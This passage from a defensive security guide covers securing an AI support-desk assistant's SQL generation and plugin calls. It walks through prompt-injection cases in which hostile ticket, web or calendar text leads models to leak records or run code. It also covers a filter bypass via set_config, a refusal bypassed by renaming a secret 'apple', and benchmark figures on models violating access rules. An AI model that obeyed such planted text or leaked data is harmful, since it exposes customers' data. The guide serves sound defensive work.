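  USING (tenant_id = current_setting('app.tenant_id'));
```

Before each query, the application sets `app.tenant_id` from the staff member's login. According to PostgreSQL, the database evaluates the policy for each row before it applies the query's own conditions, except for certain functions that cannot leak data. Rows that fail the policy might as well not exist. The results for a staff member at tenant A are:

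| Generated query | Without row-level security | With row-level security |
|---|---|---|
| Count all tickets | 2,000 | 1,200 |
| Count tenant A's tickets | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Count tenant B's tickets | 800 | 0 |
| Count tickets for each tenant | A: 1,200, B: 800 | A: 1,200 |

Some teams instead tell the model to include the tenant condition, then check that the query text contains it. A query can pass this check and still return other tenants' data. For example, a query for tickets where `tenant_id = 'A' AND status = 'open' OR priority = 'urgent'` contains the condition, but SQL applies AND before OR, so the query also returns tenant B's urgent tickets. With row-level security, the same query returns only tenant A's tickets.

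### How row-level security fails

Row-level security probably fails most often because the policy never applied to the application's account. PostgreSQL exempts superusers, roles with the `BYPASSRLS` attribute and, normally, the table's owner. Many products create their tables with the same account that later runs their queries, so that account owns the tables and sees every row. The developer can apply the policy to the owner with the `FORCE ROW LEVEL SECURITY` option, but a separate role for the question box is better because an owner can switch the policy off.

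Developers can miss this because they often test with a privileged account. Bytebase's *Postgres Row Level Security Footguns* advises testing as the application's own role. A quick way to do this is to turn off PostgreSQL's `row_security` setting, which causes an error whenever a policy would filter a query's results but doesn't disable the policies. If a tester turns it off as the question box's role and still gets rows from a table of tickets, no policy is protecting that table from that role.

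Each table needs its own policy. Row-level security is off by default on a new table, so a developer who adds a table of ticket comments and grants access to it exposes every tenant's comments. Enabling row-level security but forgetting to write the policy is safer, because PostgreSQL then returns no rows.

#### Views

A view is a stored query that users can read like a table. Reporting features often have several views because these make complicated data easier for a model to query. Arch Linux's *CREATE VIEW*, a copy of PostgreSQL's manual page, explains that PostgreSQL by default applies the row policies of the view's owner, not those of the person reading it. If that owner also owns the table, no policy applies. CYBERTEC's *View permissions and row-level security in PostgreSQL* demonstrates this with a user who has no rights on a table but can see all its rows through a view.

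Setting the view's `security_invoker` property fixes this by making PostgreSQL check the tables with the reader's permissions. A materialised view, which stores a copy of its results, can't have row policies, so the question box's role should have no access to one that contains several tenants' data.

#### Reused connections

Applications usually keep a pool of open database connections and share them among requests. If the application sets the tenant for a whole connection and a later request fails to set it again, that request runs as the previous tenant. This can happen without an attacker, and it may appear only when the product is busy.

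Setting the tenant with `SET LOCAL` is safer because the value lasts only until the transaction ends. A later query that runs without a tenant should return no rows or an error. The reviewer should look for policies that treat an empty tenant as an administrator, since one forgotten setting would then expose every tenant's data.

#### A tenant setting that the query can change

A more serious weakness of the policy above is that it depends on a setting the generated SQL may be able to change. 2ndQuadrant's *Application users vs. Row Level Security* describes this common design, in which the application puts the user's name into a session variable and the policy reads it. PostgreSQL doesn't reserve such variables for the application. A filter that allows only SELECT statements blocks the `SET` command, but pgEdge's *It Depends Using Session Variables in Postgres* explains that the `set_config`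 function does the same thing within a SELECT.

A steered model could therefore write a SELECT that switches the connection to tenant B. The read-only role wouldn't stop it, because changing a setting doesn't change any data. According to HOL's *CVE-2026-85787* (2026), the filter in Amazon's PostgreSQL plugin missed this function.

The cleanest solution is to give each tenant its own read-only database role and have the policy check the role's name. The question box then logs in as tenant A's role, and the SQL has no tenant setting to change. The role must not be a member of any other tenant's role, because PostgreSQL lets a session switch to any role it belongs to. For the same reason, logging in through a shared account and then switching to the tenant's role would let the SQL switch to another tenant's role.

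Separate roles need more administration, and opening a new connection for each question adds a short delay. The delay hardly matters for a question box, because the model takes much longer to write the query. A new connection also clears any settings left by an earlier request. A vendor with thousands of tenants may find separate roles impractical. It can keep the shared setting if it revokes the right to execute `set_config`, permits only listed functions and sends one prepared statement at a time, but this is weaker because it again depends partly on a filter.

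#### Flaws in the database

Row-level security can have bugs. AWS's *CVE-2026-14666* (2026) describes a PostgreSQL flaw, public since August 2026, in which a query could keep using an old policy after an administrator had changed a role's memberships. An attacker would have to tailor the attack to the application. Versions 18.5, 17.11, 16.15, 15.19 and 14.24 fix the flaw, and vendors that use a role for each tenant have more reason than most to upgrade.

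The documentation also warns that checks for unique values bypass row-level security. Someone who can add rows could insert a customer's email address and learn from the error that another tenant already has it. Running generated queries under a read-only role prevents them from being used this way.

### How well models follow access rules

A vendor could put the access rules in the prompt and expect the model to obey them. Fei and colleagues (2026) measured how well this works in *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control*. They took questions from three existing benchmarks covering 53 databases and used a language model to invent plausible job roles for each database, such as a sales analyst, with each role limited to certain columns and operations. At least three of four human reviewers had to approve each database's roles. Pairing questions with roles produced 21,502 cases,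 and the correct response to each was either a query or a refusal.

In the results below, a violation means the model wrote a query when it should have refused, or used something the role didn't permit. The percentages are shares of all cases tested.

| Model | Violations on Spider | Violations on BIRD | Violations on LiveSQLBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.6% | 10.5% | 17.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 3.6% | 12.7% | 19.7% |
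| GPT-4o-mini | 17.0% | 29.7% | 25.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 7.7% | 13.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.9% | 21.2% | 35.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Reasoning | 2.1% | 8.8% | 26.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Coder | 33.6% | 49.9% | 45.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 34.1% | 33.4% | 60.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 50.2% | 66.4% | 72.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 36.9% | 56.2% | 59.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B | 49.7% | 65.9% | 73.2% |
| Snowflake R1 7B | 48.7% | 65.1% | 82.0% |
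| Llama 3 SQLCoder 8B | 50.4% | 66.2% | Not tested |

The weakest models barely applied the rules. On BIRD, 65% of the cases called for a refusal, and four small models had violation rates of 65 to 66%, so they answered almost every case. Two of the four, Snowflake R1 and SQLCoder, are specialised in writing SQL. The best models had far lower violation rates, but none reached zero on any benchmark, and violations became more frequent as queries joined more tables.

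These rates overstate how much data would leak. In about two thirds of GPT-5-mini's violations on BIRD, the query used only permitted columns, so it would mostly have given a wrong answer to a question the model should have declined. In the rest, about 4.5% of all cases, the query tried to read a forbidden column. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably score better. However, the questions were ordinary ones, not deliberate attacks.

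Common remedies had serious drawbacks. When Fei and colleagues removed forbidden columns from the schema given to the model, GPT-5-mini's violations on BIRD rose from 12.7% to 26.8%, because it refused less often and correctly guessed the names of more forbidden columns. Training SQLCoder on examples with roles reduced its violations on Spider from 50% to 6%, but the trained model refused a permitted question in 20% of all cases.

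Another option is to have a second model check the first one's query against the policy. Klisura and colleagues found that this improved refusals. For GPT-4o-mini on BIRD, a combined score for catching forbidden requests without blocking others rose from 0.70 to 0.85 out of 1. That is a useful gain, but the second model can also make mistakes, and longer policies made all the systems they tested less reliable.

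Models' compliance with access rules therefore can't replace enforcement in the database, and Fei and colleagues don't propose that it should. Rules in a prompt appear in the same context as text that may be hostile, whereas the database applies its permissions in the same way to every query. A model that knows the rules can still help explain results. For example, if row-level security limits a staff member to their own company's tickets, asking for the number of tickets across all companies returns 1,200 with no warning, unless the model adds that the figure covers only their company.

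### Controlling columns while the model writes

A newer method prevents the model from naming a forbidden column at all. Miyamoto, Xin and Yamana (2026), in *Policy-Conditioned Constrained Decoding for Column-Level Access Control in Text-to-SQL*, give each column one of four policies:

- A public column can appear anywhere.
- A hidden column can't appear at all.
- A condition-only column can select or match rows but not appear in the result.
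- An aggregate-only column can appear only inside a count, sum or average.

With an aggregate-only salary column, a query could return the average salary but not a list of salaries.

A model normally chooses each token from a list of candidates with different probabilities. When the next token would name a column, ordinary code works out which part of the query the model is writing and removes the columns the policy forbids there. If no permitted column remains, the system refuses.

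On three benchmarks and three open models, this method let through no violations and used at most 10% more tokens than ordinary prompting. On one of these benchmarks, a second-model check like the one Klisura and colleagues tested let through violations in 0.48% to 28.76% of cases, depending on the model. In the best result, 88.7% of questions led to a query that obeyed the policy and ran without error.

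However, the queries were often wrong. With the largest open model, the results matched the reference answer for 48.2% of the questions the policy permitted on one benchmark and 18.2% on another, although most alternatives did no better with that model. The method also needs access to the model's internal probabilities, which rules out most commercial models, and it supports only part of SQL.

The method's most important limitation for the support desk is that it controls columns but not rows, so the query that counts all 2,000 tickets would pass. A team that runs its own model could add the method so that fewer queries are rejected. PostgreSQL's column permissions can already hide a column completely, and a view can provide averages without the underlying values.

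### What permitted columns can reveal

Even when all of these controls are enforced perfectly, a user may be able to work out a forbidden value from permitted ones. In an example from Fei and colleagues, a role can't read salaries but can read hourly wages and hours worked, and multiplying the two gives a close estimate of the salary. Their benchmark doesn't count this as a violation.

Averages can reveal individual values too. Suppose ten employees earn 50,000 on average, and the average without one of them is 49,000. The ten earn 500,000 in total and the nine earn 441,000, so the employee left out earns 59,000. Both queries use the salary column only inside an average. Requiring at least five people in each group wouldn't help, because the groups have ten and nine. Miyamoto and colleagues' guarantee also covers only one query at a time.

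A question box makes it easier to work out a hidden figure by subtracting one total from another, because a user can ask many slightly different questions without knowing SQL. Researchers have proposed adding random noise to totals, which makes the subtraction unreliable but also makes every report slightly inaccurate. There is no agreed practice for ordinary business products. A reasonable minimum is for the data's owner to review the permitted columns together and remove any that reveal a forbidden one. Very sensitive figures, such as salaries, are better left out of the question box and published in fixed reports.

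Row-level security at least keeps this problem within one company. Tenant B's rows are never included in tenant A's totals, so nobody can infer them from those totals, however many questions they ask.

### Baseline checks for generated queries

As with displayed output, most of these checks don't need the model. The tester can send SQL directly to the code that runs the model's queries, using the question box's database role. The test database needs at least two tenants, with a known number of rows for each.

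| Check | Pass condition |
|---|---|
| Need for free SQL | The team has recorded why fixed templates are not enough. Where it uses templates, the tenant value comes from the login and never from the model. |
| Database role | The question box has its own role, which owns no tables, is not a superuser and lacks `BYPASSRLS`. Attempts to add, change or delete a row fail. |
| Columns | The role can read only the columns that the feature needs. The data's owner has reviewed what those columns reveal together. |
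| Statements | The application rejects anything except a single SELECT, including two statements in one request. |
| Functions | Only listed functions run. The application rejects test calls to other functions in every part of a query, including calls with quotation marks or comments. |
| Time and size | The application cancels a slow test query even after the session changes its own time limit. It stops reading a result that is too large, including one with a single huge cell. |
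| Tenant separation | As tenant A, a count of all rows returns only tenant A's number, and a count of tenant B's rows returns 0. The tester repeats this for every table and view that the role can read. |
| Missing tenant | A query that runs without a tenant returns no rows or an error. |
| Changed tenant | As tenant A, no permitted query can change the tenant setting or switch to another role. |
| Reused connections | After a request from tenant A, a request from tenant B on the same connection returns only tenant B's rows, and no changed settings remain. |
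| Prompt text | Only authorised staff can edit the schema descriptions and glossary that the model receives. |
| Versions | The database, the plugin and the query parser have current security fixes, and their developers still maintain them. |

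## Checking whether one plugin's data can trigger another plugin's action

The support desk's assistant reads strangers' tickets and has plugins for customer records and email. If the text of a ticket can make the assistant use those plugins, strangers can in effect use them. The best defence for most features is to disable plugins that can take actions whenever the model's context contains outside text. This takes little work and doesn't depend on the model detecting an attack. A feature that has to read outside text and take actions in the same task needs rules in ordinary code, which stop attacks reliably but also block some legitimate work.

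### How a ticket can send an email

Suppose a stranger called Ben wants the details of Ana, another customer of the same company:

1. Ben emails a ticket about a late parcel. Hidden text tells the assistant to look up Ana's record and email it to Ben.
2. A staff member clicks "Summarise", and the application adds the ticket to the model's context.
3. The model calls the customer-records plugin and receives Ana's record.
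4. The model calls the email plugin, with Ben's address as the recipient and the record as the message.
5. The application sends the message from the staff member's mailbox.

Each plugin call is valid, and nothing in an ordinary agent shows that Ben's text prompted it. Ben has no right to open Ana's record or the staff member's mailbox, but the assistant is allowed to open both and does so for him, which makes it a confused deputy.

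Cross-site request forgery (CSRF) is a similar fault in web applications. For example, a user logged in to a bank opens a hostile page, which makes the browser send the bank a payment request. The browser adds the user's login cookie automatically, so the request looks genuine. In 2023 Rehberger named the plugin version "cross-plugin request forgery".

Forged plugin calls are harder to contain than cross-site request forgery (CSRF) on websites. In CSRF, the hostile page usually can't read the target site's reply, so the attacker gains mainly from requests that change something. With plugins, requests that only read data are dangerous too, as Embrace the Red's *OpenAI Removes the "Chat with Code" Plugin From Store* points out, because the model receives the answer and can send it on. Websites stop CSRF by putting an unpredictable value in their own forms and rejecting requests that lack it.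 That method doesn't carry over directly to plugins, because genuine and forged calls come from the same model over the same connection.

### Cases from 2023 to 2026

Embrace the Red's *ChatGPT Plugin Exploit Explained* describes Rehberger's original demonstration. A user asked ChatGPT to open a web page with WebPilot, a browsing plugin. Text on the page made ChatGPT call a second plugin, Zapier, which had access to the user's email. ChatGPT summarised the latest email in 20 words, added the summary to a web address and used WebPilot to load that address, which delivered the summary to the attacker. Willison's *Let ChatGPT visit a website and have your email stolen* (2023) calls it the first working attack of this kind on ChatGPT plugins that he had seen. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT Plugins Open Security Holes From PDFs, Websites and More* describes reproducing a harmless version, in which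 a request to summarise an article also started a flight search.

Zapier responded by requiring confirmation from the logged-in user. An ordinary confirmation link in the chat would not have been enough, because the hostile page could have included an instruction for ChatGPT to open it.

*PoC Attack Targeting Atlassian's Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Waizel, Attiya and Bamberger, 2025) demonstrates the same fault in support tickets. In the attack, an outsider submits a hostile ticket to Jira Service Management, Atlassian's support-desk product. When a support engineer processes the ticket with a model connected to Atlassian's plugin, the model collects internal data with the engineer's rights and writes it into the ticket, where the outsider can read it. A reviewer should therefore treat a reply or comment on a ticket as a way of sending data out, which a control that watches only email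 and web requests would miss.

Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* describes a longer route. Many companies automatically copy support emails from Zendesk into Jira, where developers track their work. In Zenity's test, a developer asked Cursor, an AI code editor, to handle one of these tickets. Cursor refused when the ticket mentioned API keys, but complied when Zenity called the secret an "apple" and described what the text looked like. Cursor's makers called this a known issue and advised users to connect only to servers with trusted content. That advice is hard to follow because Jira looks like an internal system even when strangers write some of its tickets. Snyk's *cursor jira mcp vulnerability explained* (2025) recommends checking combinations of plugins for such "toxic flows", since each plugin can seem harmless when a team reviews it alone.

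The 2026 cases show that outside text can also cause programs to run. LayerX's *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* describes a calendar event containing instructions to download and run code. When the user asked Claude to check the latest events and "take care of it", Claude passed the instructions to another extension, Desktop Commander, which ran the code on the user's computer without asking. LayerX gave the flaw the maximum severity score. Anthropic declined to fix it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix*.

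That score probably overstates the risk to a typical user, who would need to have installed both extensions and made a very open-ended request. But people do make such requests, which leave the model to infer what the user has authorised.

A second case from 2026 involved Sentry, a service developers use to collect error reports from their software. Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* reports that the security firm Tenet put commands into fake error reports, which coding agents treated as repair advice and ran. Hackread's *Agentjacking* reports that Tenet found 2,388 organisations with exposed Sentry addresses, and that agents at more than 100 companies ran its test code.

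### Separating plugins that read from plugins that act

The simplest control is to give the model only the plugins that the current task needs. The "Summarise" button needs only the ticket. If the application doesn't offer the records and email plugins in that context, and rejects calls to them, Ben's attack ends at step 3. This applies Meta's Rule of Two to each task separately.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this idea in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*. They used AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office, travel, banking and chat tasks with planted attacks. Before each task, a model removed every tool the task didn't seem to need. Successful attacks fell from 152 to 20. The remaining ones presumably used tools that the task needed anyway. A fixed list of tools for each button should work at least as well on the support desk, because a developer can write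 it in advance and no model has to choose the tools.

Staff will still want to send replies, so the application can start a second, empty context in which the staff member says what to send. The danger is that a developer may paste the ticket summary into this second context as part of the request.

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, show how including outside text in a request between agents undoes the separation of their contexts. They built a team of three agents, each with its own strong defence, and asked it to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. The applicant database contained a hidden instruction to send the data to an outside email address. The agent that read the database and the agent that coordinated the work both ignored it. But the coordinator included the summary in its request to the third agent, which treated the whole request as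 coming from its user and emailed the data out. To prevent this, the application should pass outside text between contexts as a separate piece of data that the acting model never reads.

Plugins that take actions also need limits. OpenAI compares an agent with a human support worker who can issue refunds. The worker's employer expects some customers to mislead the worker, so its software caps the refunds. The support desk could similarly limit how many messages the assistant sends in an hour. Allowing email only to the person who opened the ticket would not stop Ben, because he opened it.

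### Fixing the plan before the model reads untrusted data

Some tasks need reading and acting together, such as emailing a customer the answer to a question in their ticket. For these, an application can decide on the steps before the model sees the ticket. CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, does this with two models:

1. A privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a short program that lists the plugin calls to make.
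2. Ordinary code runs the program and stores each plugin's answer in a variable. The privileged model never sees the contents.
3. If a step requires understanding the text, a quarantined model reads it. That model has no plugins and can only return a value to the program.
4. Before each plugin call, the code checks where the values came from and whether the rules allow the call.

For the request "summarise this ticket", the program would fetch the ticket, have the quarantined model summarise it and display the result. Ben's text could spoil the summary but couldn't add a records lookup or an email. If the program contains branches, outside text can affect which one runs but can't create a new one.

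This doesn't work when the right steps depend on the ticket, as with a request to "deal with this ticket". As a compromise, Costa and colleagues suggest having the quarantined model answer a yes-or-no question about the text or pick from a short list, such as refund, address change or delivery question. The planning model receives only that answer. Ben could still cause a wrong choice, so each option on the list has to be safe even if an attacker chooses it.

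### Tracking where data came from

A fixed plan doesn't protect the values it uses. Suppose a staff member asks the assistant to look up the customer on Ben's ticket and email that customer their delivery details. The plan includes a lookup and an email, and Ben's text can influence which record the quarantined model picks. The application also needs to track where each value came from and who may see it.

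Costa and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, built this into a system called FIDES. Ordinary code attaches two labels to every piece of data. One shows whether the source is trusted, and anything derived partly from an untrusted source becomes untrusted. The other lists who may read the data. When the application combines two pieces, only people on both lists may read the result:

- Ana's record: {staff, Ana}
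- Ben's ticket: {staff, Ben}
- A message based on both: {staff, Ana} ∩ {staff, Ben} = {staff}

Ben isn't on the final list, so the code blocks the email to him. If Ana had opened the ticket, both lists would have included her, and the code could have sent the email.

FIDES applies two basic rules to these labels. It allows a plugin call with serious consequences only if the decision to make the call came from trusted text, and it allows a call that sends data only if every recipient may read that data. The second rule limits the damage from an attack but doesn't prevent it. For example, Ben could still make the assistant send Ana a confusing email.

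The labels must come from the plugin's code, because a model can mistake one part of an answer for another. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested emails whose body contained text that looked like the start of a second email from a trusted sender. Models often took the false sender as real, even when the software had marked the attacker's punctuation as plain text. Across six models, forgeries in JSON, a common data format, succeeded 31% to 43% of the time. Several defences that had stopped almost all attacks that used hidden instructions still let through up to half of these attacks, because forged data contains no instruction to detect. On the support desk, the code should take a customer's email address from the database field, so that the model never copies it from text.

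### What these designs cost in completed tasks

With its rules on, FIDES stopped all the attacks in the AgentDojo test but completed far fewer tasks than an unprotected agent. The table shows Costa and colleagues' results with GPT-4o when there was no attack. The averages weight each group of tasks equally.

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no rules | 75% | 70% | 99% | 93% | 84% |
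| Ordinary agent, with rules | 37% | 73% | 38% | 20% | 42% |
| FIDES, with rules | 59% | 41% | 53% | 48% | 50% |

FIDES recovers some of the performance lost to the rules, mainly because it hides untrusted text in variables, which keeps the planning model's context trusted for longer. It did poorly in travel largely because GPT-4o often misused the variables. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, the travel figure rose from 41% to 68%.

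CaMeL shows a similar pattern. *AgentSys* (2026) reports that, with the small model GPT-4o-mini, CaMeL reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 31% to zero, but also reduced the share of tasks completed from 64% to 30%. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models on industrial tasks that require several agents. Giving each agent CaMeL lowered the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. In a separate test of attacks on teams of agents, the average attack success rate fell from 12.9% to 0.2%. It fell to zero when the researchers also stopped agents from passing outside text to one another as instructions.

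Without CaMeL, GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks in that test, but Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that attackers who adapt their methods have had some success against every leading model tested at large scale. The stricter designs are worth their drawbacks mainly where one successful attack would do serious harm.

Part of the measured drop in agents' scores also comes from how researchers make the comparison. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, point out that researchers score an unprotected agent as if nobody has to approve its actions, while real products often ask the user before anything important. They therefore counted how many approvals each design would need. Their system, Prudentia, extends FIDES by giving the planning model the rules so that it can avoid breaking them. It needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals than FIDES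 and completed up to 9% more tasks without any.

Prudentia can also ask the user to approve a piece of data once instead of approving every action based on it. An email with ten tasks then needs one approval instead of ten. This is convenient for a to-do list from a colleague but risky for a ticket, because a staff member who approves the visible complaint also approves any hidden text. The support desk shouldn't offer this option for text from strangers.

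None of these designs can help much when the user asks an agent to follow a document's instructions. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes a benchmark task in which the user tells the agent to read a file and do exactly what it says. With its rules off, CaMeL wrote a program that carried out whatever instructions the file contained, including an attacker's. Turning the rules on blocked every attack, but CaMeL then completed far fewer tasks. Several independent systems have failed on the same kind of task, so the request itself is probably the problem. A product should not offer to carry out instructions from a stranger's ticket.

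Extra computation is another obstacle, besides the drop in completed tasks. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) reviewed 41 defences and found that 33 need it. CaMeL also needs a description of the exact format of every plugin's answer, because the privileged model writes its program before seeing any answers. For a small vendor, separate contexts and a few rules at the email plugin will usually be a better first step than adopting a new design.

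### Instructions in a plugin's own description

CaMeL and FIDES both rely on plugin descriptions being trustworthy. The application adds each plugin's name, description and parameter list to the context to guide when the model calls it. Microsoft's *Protecting against indirect prompt injection attacks in MCP* (2025) explains that an attacker can hide instructions in a description, a method known as tool poisoning. Users normally don't see the description, and the model may follow the hidden instructions without calling that plugin. For example, a calendar plugin's description could contain an instruction to send a copy of every customer record to an outside address.

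A plugin's description may also change after the team approves it. If the plugin is on someone else's server, a harmless description can become hostile a month later, which researchers call a "rug pull". The parameters need checking too. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026) warns that an attacker can add hidden parameters or harmful default values while the plugin appears to work normally. Atlassian says a model may also choose a hostile plugin because its name closely resembles a genuine one.

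Pinning prevents a plugin from changing unnoticed after approval. When someone approves a plugin, the application stores its names, descriptions and parameters, or a hash (a short code calculated from them). At each connection, the application checks the plugin against this record and blocks it if anything has changed, until a person has read and approved the new text. The application should identify plugins by their verified server address, so that another plugin can't replace one just by using a similar name.

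Pinning can't detect a change in how the plugin's server behaves if the description stays the same. It also doesn't affect the data a plugin returns, so it wouldn't stop Ben's ticket. A team can reduce the remaining risk by running important plugins itself, from a fixed version of the code.

### What an approval dialogue has to show

Human approval is the usual answer when a call is neither clearly safe nor clearly forbidden. It works only if the staff member can see what will happen. For Ben's email, the dialogue should show:

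- which plugin will act, and from whose mailbox
- the recipient's full address, with a warning if it is outside the company
- the complete message and any attachments
- the outside text that was in the context, such as the ticket.

Ordinary code should fill in these details from the actual plugin call, because if the model writes the explanation, a hostile ticket can make it describe the leak as a routine delivery check. The application must send exactly what the user approved and ask again if anything changes. As in Zapier's fix, the approval must come from the user's logged-in session, through a button that the model can't press.

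When ChatGPT is about to send a third party information from the conversation, OpenAI may show the user that information before asking for confirmation. Embrace the Red suggests letting users edit the data before it is sent, which would also give them a reason to read it.

Even a good dialogue fails if people stop reading it, and most of the developers in Anthropic's test did not refuse a dangerous request. There seem to be no comparable published figures for office or support staff. The Coalition for Secure AI warns of users who approve requests by reflex, but doesn't measure how often this happens. Zenity Labs says developers commonly let Cursor act without asking because "approving every tool call is exhausting".

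The number of approval requests therefore matters as much as their design. The support desk should block clearly harmful calls, allow harmless ones without asking, and show the user a dialogue only for the few in between. Deciding which calls are harmless needs care, as Copilot Cowork's exemption for messages to the user's own inbox showed.

### Where each control stops Ben's ticket

| Control | Effect on the attack | Remaining weakness |
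|---|---|---|
| Separate contexts | Stops it at step 3, because the summarising context has no records or email plugin | Fails if the application passes the ticket's text to an acting model as an instruction |
| Plan fixed in advance | Stops it at step 3, because the plan for a summary contains no lookup | If the user's request needs a lookup and an email, Ben can still influence their contents |
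| Data labels and rules | Stops it at step 4, because Ben may not read Ana's record | Depends on correct labels for every plugin |
| Pinned descriptions | None, because the instructions are in the ticket | Stops a different attack, in which a plugin's description changes |
| Human approval | Can stop it at step 4, if the staff member notices the address and the record | Many people approve without reading |

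For the support desk, the best combination is separate contexts for summaries and a rule that the email plugin sends a customer's record only to that customer. The plugin only has to compare the recipient's address with the record, so the vendor can add the rule without building a full labelling system. Unusual messages that pass the rule can then require staff approval.

### Baseline checks for calls between plugins

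For these checks too, the tester can replace the model with a short script that requests the same plugin calls a deceived model would.

| Check | Pass condition |
|---|---|
| Plugins for each task | Every context that can contain outside text has a written list of the plugins it needs. A scripted call to any other plugin fails. |
| Text passed between contexts | Outside text never becomes part of another model's instructions. The application passes it as data that the acting model can't read. |
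| Actions after outside text | Once a test ticket is in the context, scripted calls that send, change or delete anything fail or wait for approval. This includes ticket replies, comments and calendar invitations. |
| Recipients | Code takes customers' addresses directly from the database. An attempt to email Ana's record to Ben fails, even if Ben opened the ticket. |
| Running programs | No context with outside text can reach a plugin that runs programs or commands. |
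| Plugin descriptions | Changing one word of a description, or one parameter, blocks the plugin until a named person approves the new version. |
| Plugin identity | A test plugin with almost the same name as an approved one can't connect. |
| Approval dialogue | The dialogue shows the full recipient and content, taken from the actual call. The script can't press the button or change the message after approval. |
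| Actions without approval | The team has a list of actions that need no approval. None of them can send data out, including through a message to the user's own inbox. |
| Switching approval off | Users can't turn off approval for actions that send data outside the company or delete it. |
| Log | For each call, the log shows the plugin, the values passed, the outside sources in the context and who approved it. |

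## Checking identity and tenant separation in plugin calls

The controls in the previous section limit which plugin calls the support desk's assistant can make. The plugin that receives a call must also check whose call it is and whether that person may see or change the record. It can do this reliably only with a token it has verified, because a user name, tenant number or session ID passed along by the model is not proof of identity or permission. Data can also cross from one customer to another without an attack, so a reviewer should test for this directly, using accounts at two tenants.

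### Access tokens, scope and audience

Suppose Mia, who works for tenant A, connects the assistant to the customer-records plugin. She logs in and approves the connection, and an authorisation server issues an access token. The application attaches this token to each later call. MCP builds on OAuth, the usual standard for issuing such tokens. Mia's token could contain:

- User: Mia
- Tenant: A
- Scope: `records:read`, the kind of action the token permits
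- Audience: the web address of the customer-records plugin, the only service that should accept the token
- Expiry: ten minutes after issue

The tenant isn't a standard field, so the vendor has to add it to the token or look it up from the user's ID.

The `records:read` scope doesn't show which records Mia may read, because staff at tenant B have it too. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* lists common mistakes, including relying on a token's scopes without further checks on the server and using a catch-all scope such as "full-access", which makes a stolen token far more damaging. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the authorisation server establishes who the user is and what they were granted, while the plugin checks "is this token valid here, and does policy allow this call".

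The current MCP specification, dated 28 July 2026, makes authorisation optional. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets rules for web plugins that support authorisation, but a plugin with no access control can still comply with MCP. UpGuard's *Shared Context* describes one result, an MCP server that exposed a private equity firm's data to the whole internet. UpGuard, a security company, found the server on Friday 20 March 2026 and notified the firm. The data was still accessible on Monday, when UpGuard emailed two employees at their personal addresses, and became inaccessible later that day. A reviewer should therefore begin by calling the plugin without a token.

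### One call from Mia to an outside service

Suppose the plugin fetches its records from an outside sales system. When Mia asks for a customer's phone number, the call should go like this:

1. Mia sends her question. The application verifies her login and keeps her user ID and tenant in ordinary code, outside the model's context.
2. The model requests a lookup of customer 4711. The application checks that this task may use the plugin and attaches Mia's token, which the model never sees.
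3. The plugin checks that a trusted authorisation server issued the token, that the token is still valid, that it names this plugin as its audience and that its scope covers the lookup.
4. The plugin checks that customer 4711 belongs to tenant A and that Mia may see the record.
5. The plugin calls the sales system with a different token, issued by that system's own authorisation server. The sales system makes the same checks as in steps 3 and 4.
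6. The plugin returns the record, and the application adds it to Mia's context only.

MCP covers step 3 in detail. The application must send the token with every request and never put it in a web address, where logs could record it. The plugin must return error 401 for an invalid or expired token. If the token's scope is too narrow, the plugin should return error 403 and name the missing scope, so the application can ask Mia for it. A product can start with read permission and request more when somebody first needs to change a record.

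The audience check can fail without anyone noticing. When the application requests a token, it must name the plugin in the `resource` field. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* notes that this ties the token to the plugin only if the authorisation server supports the feature. The reviewer should try a real token issued for one plugin on a second plugin, which should reject it.

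No protocol can cover step 4, because only the vendor knows which records belong to whom.

### Why a model's request is not an authorisation decision

The model writes the arguments in a plugin call, so they can't establish what Mia is allowed to do. If customer 4711 belongs to tenant B, the plugin should refuse the call whether Mia mistyped the number, the model miscopied it, or it came from a ticket. An argument such as `requested_by: administrator` doesn't prove that she has permission, since the model could have copied that from a ticket too.

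Even perfect identity checks don't stop an attacker from putting malicious instructions in a ticket. In late 2025 the security company AppOmni published a test of Now Assist, the AI agents in ServiceNow's business software. Its researcher Aaron Costello created a user who could open tickets but not read other people's. The user opened a ticket with instructions for any agent that read it to copy in the text of a second, restricted ticket. When an administrator asked an agent to process the ticket, that agent used a more powerful one to do the copying. The user could then read the restricted text, even though ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on.

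By default, the agents ran with the rights of the person who started them. The administrator was allowed to read both tickets, so every check in the list above would have passed. The Hacker News (2025) quotes Costello as calling this expected behaviour under certain default settings, not a bug in the AI. ServiceNow agreed that the behaviour was intended and clarified its documentation.

A token shows whose rights a call uses, but not whose text prompted it. The support desk therefore needs both the checks in this section and the previous section's limits on outside text. For ServiceNow, AppOmni recommends human supervision of tools that change records or send email. It also recommends separating agents into teams so that a harmless agent can't call on a powerful one.

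### Why a plugin must not forward Mia's token

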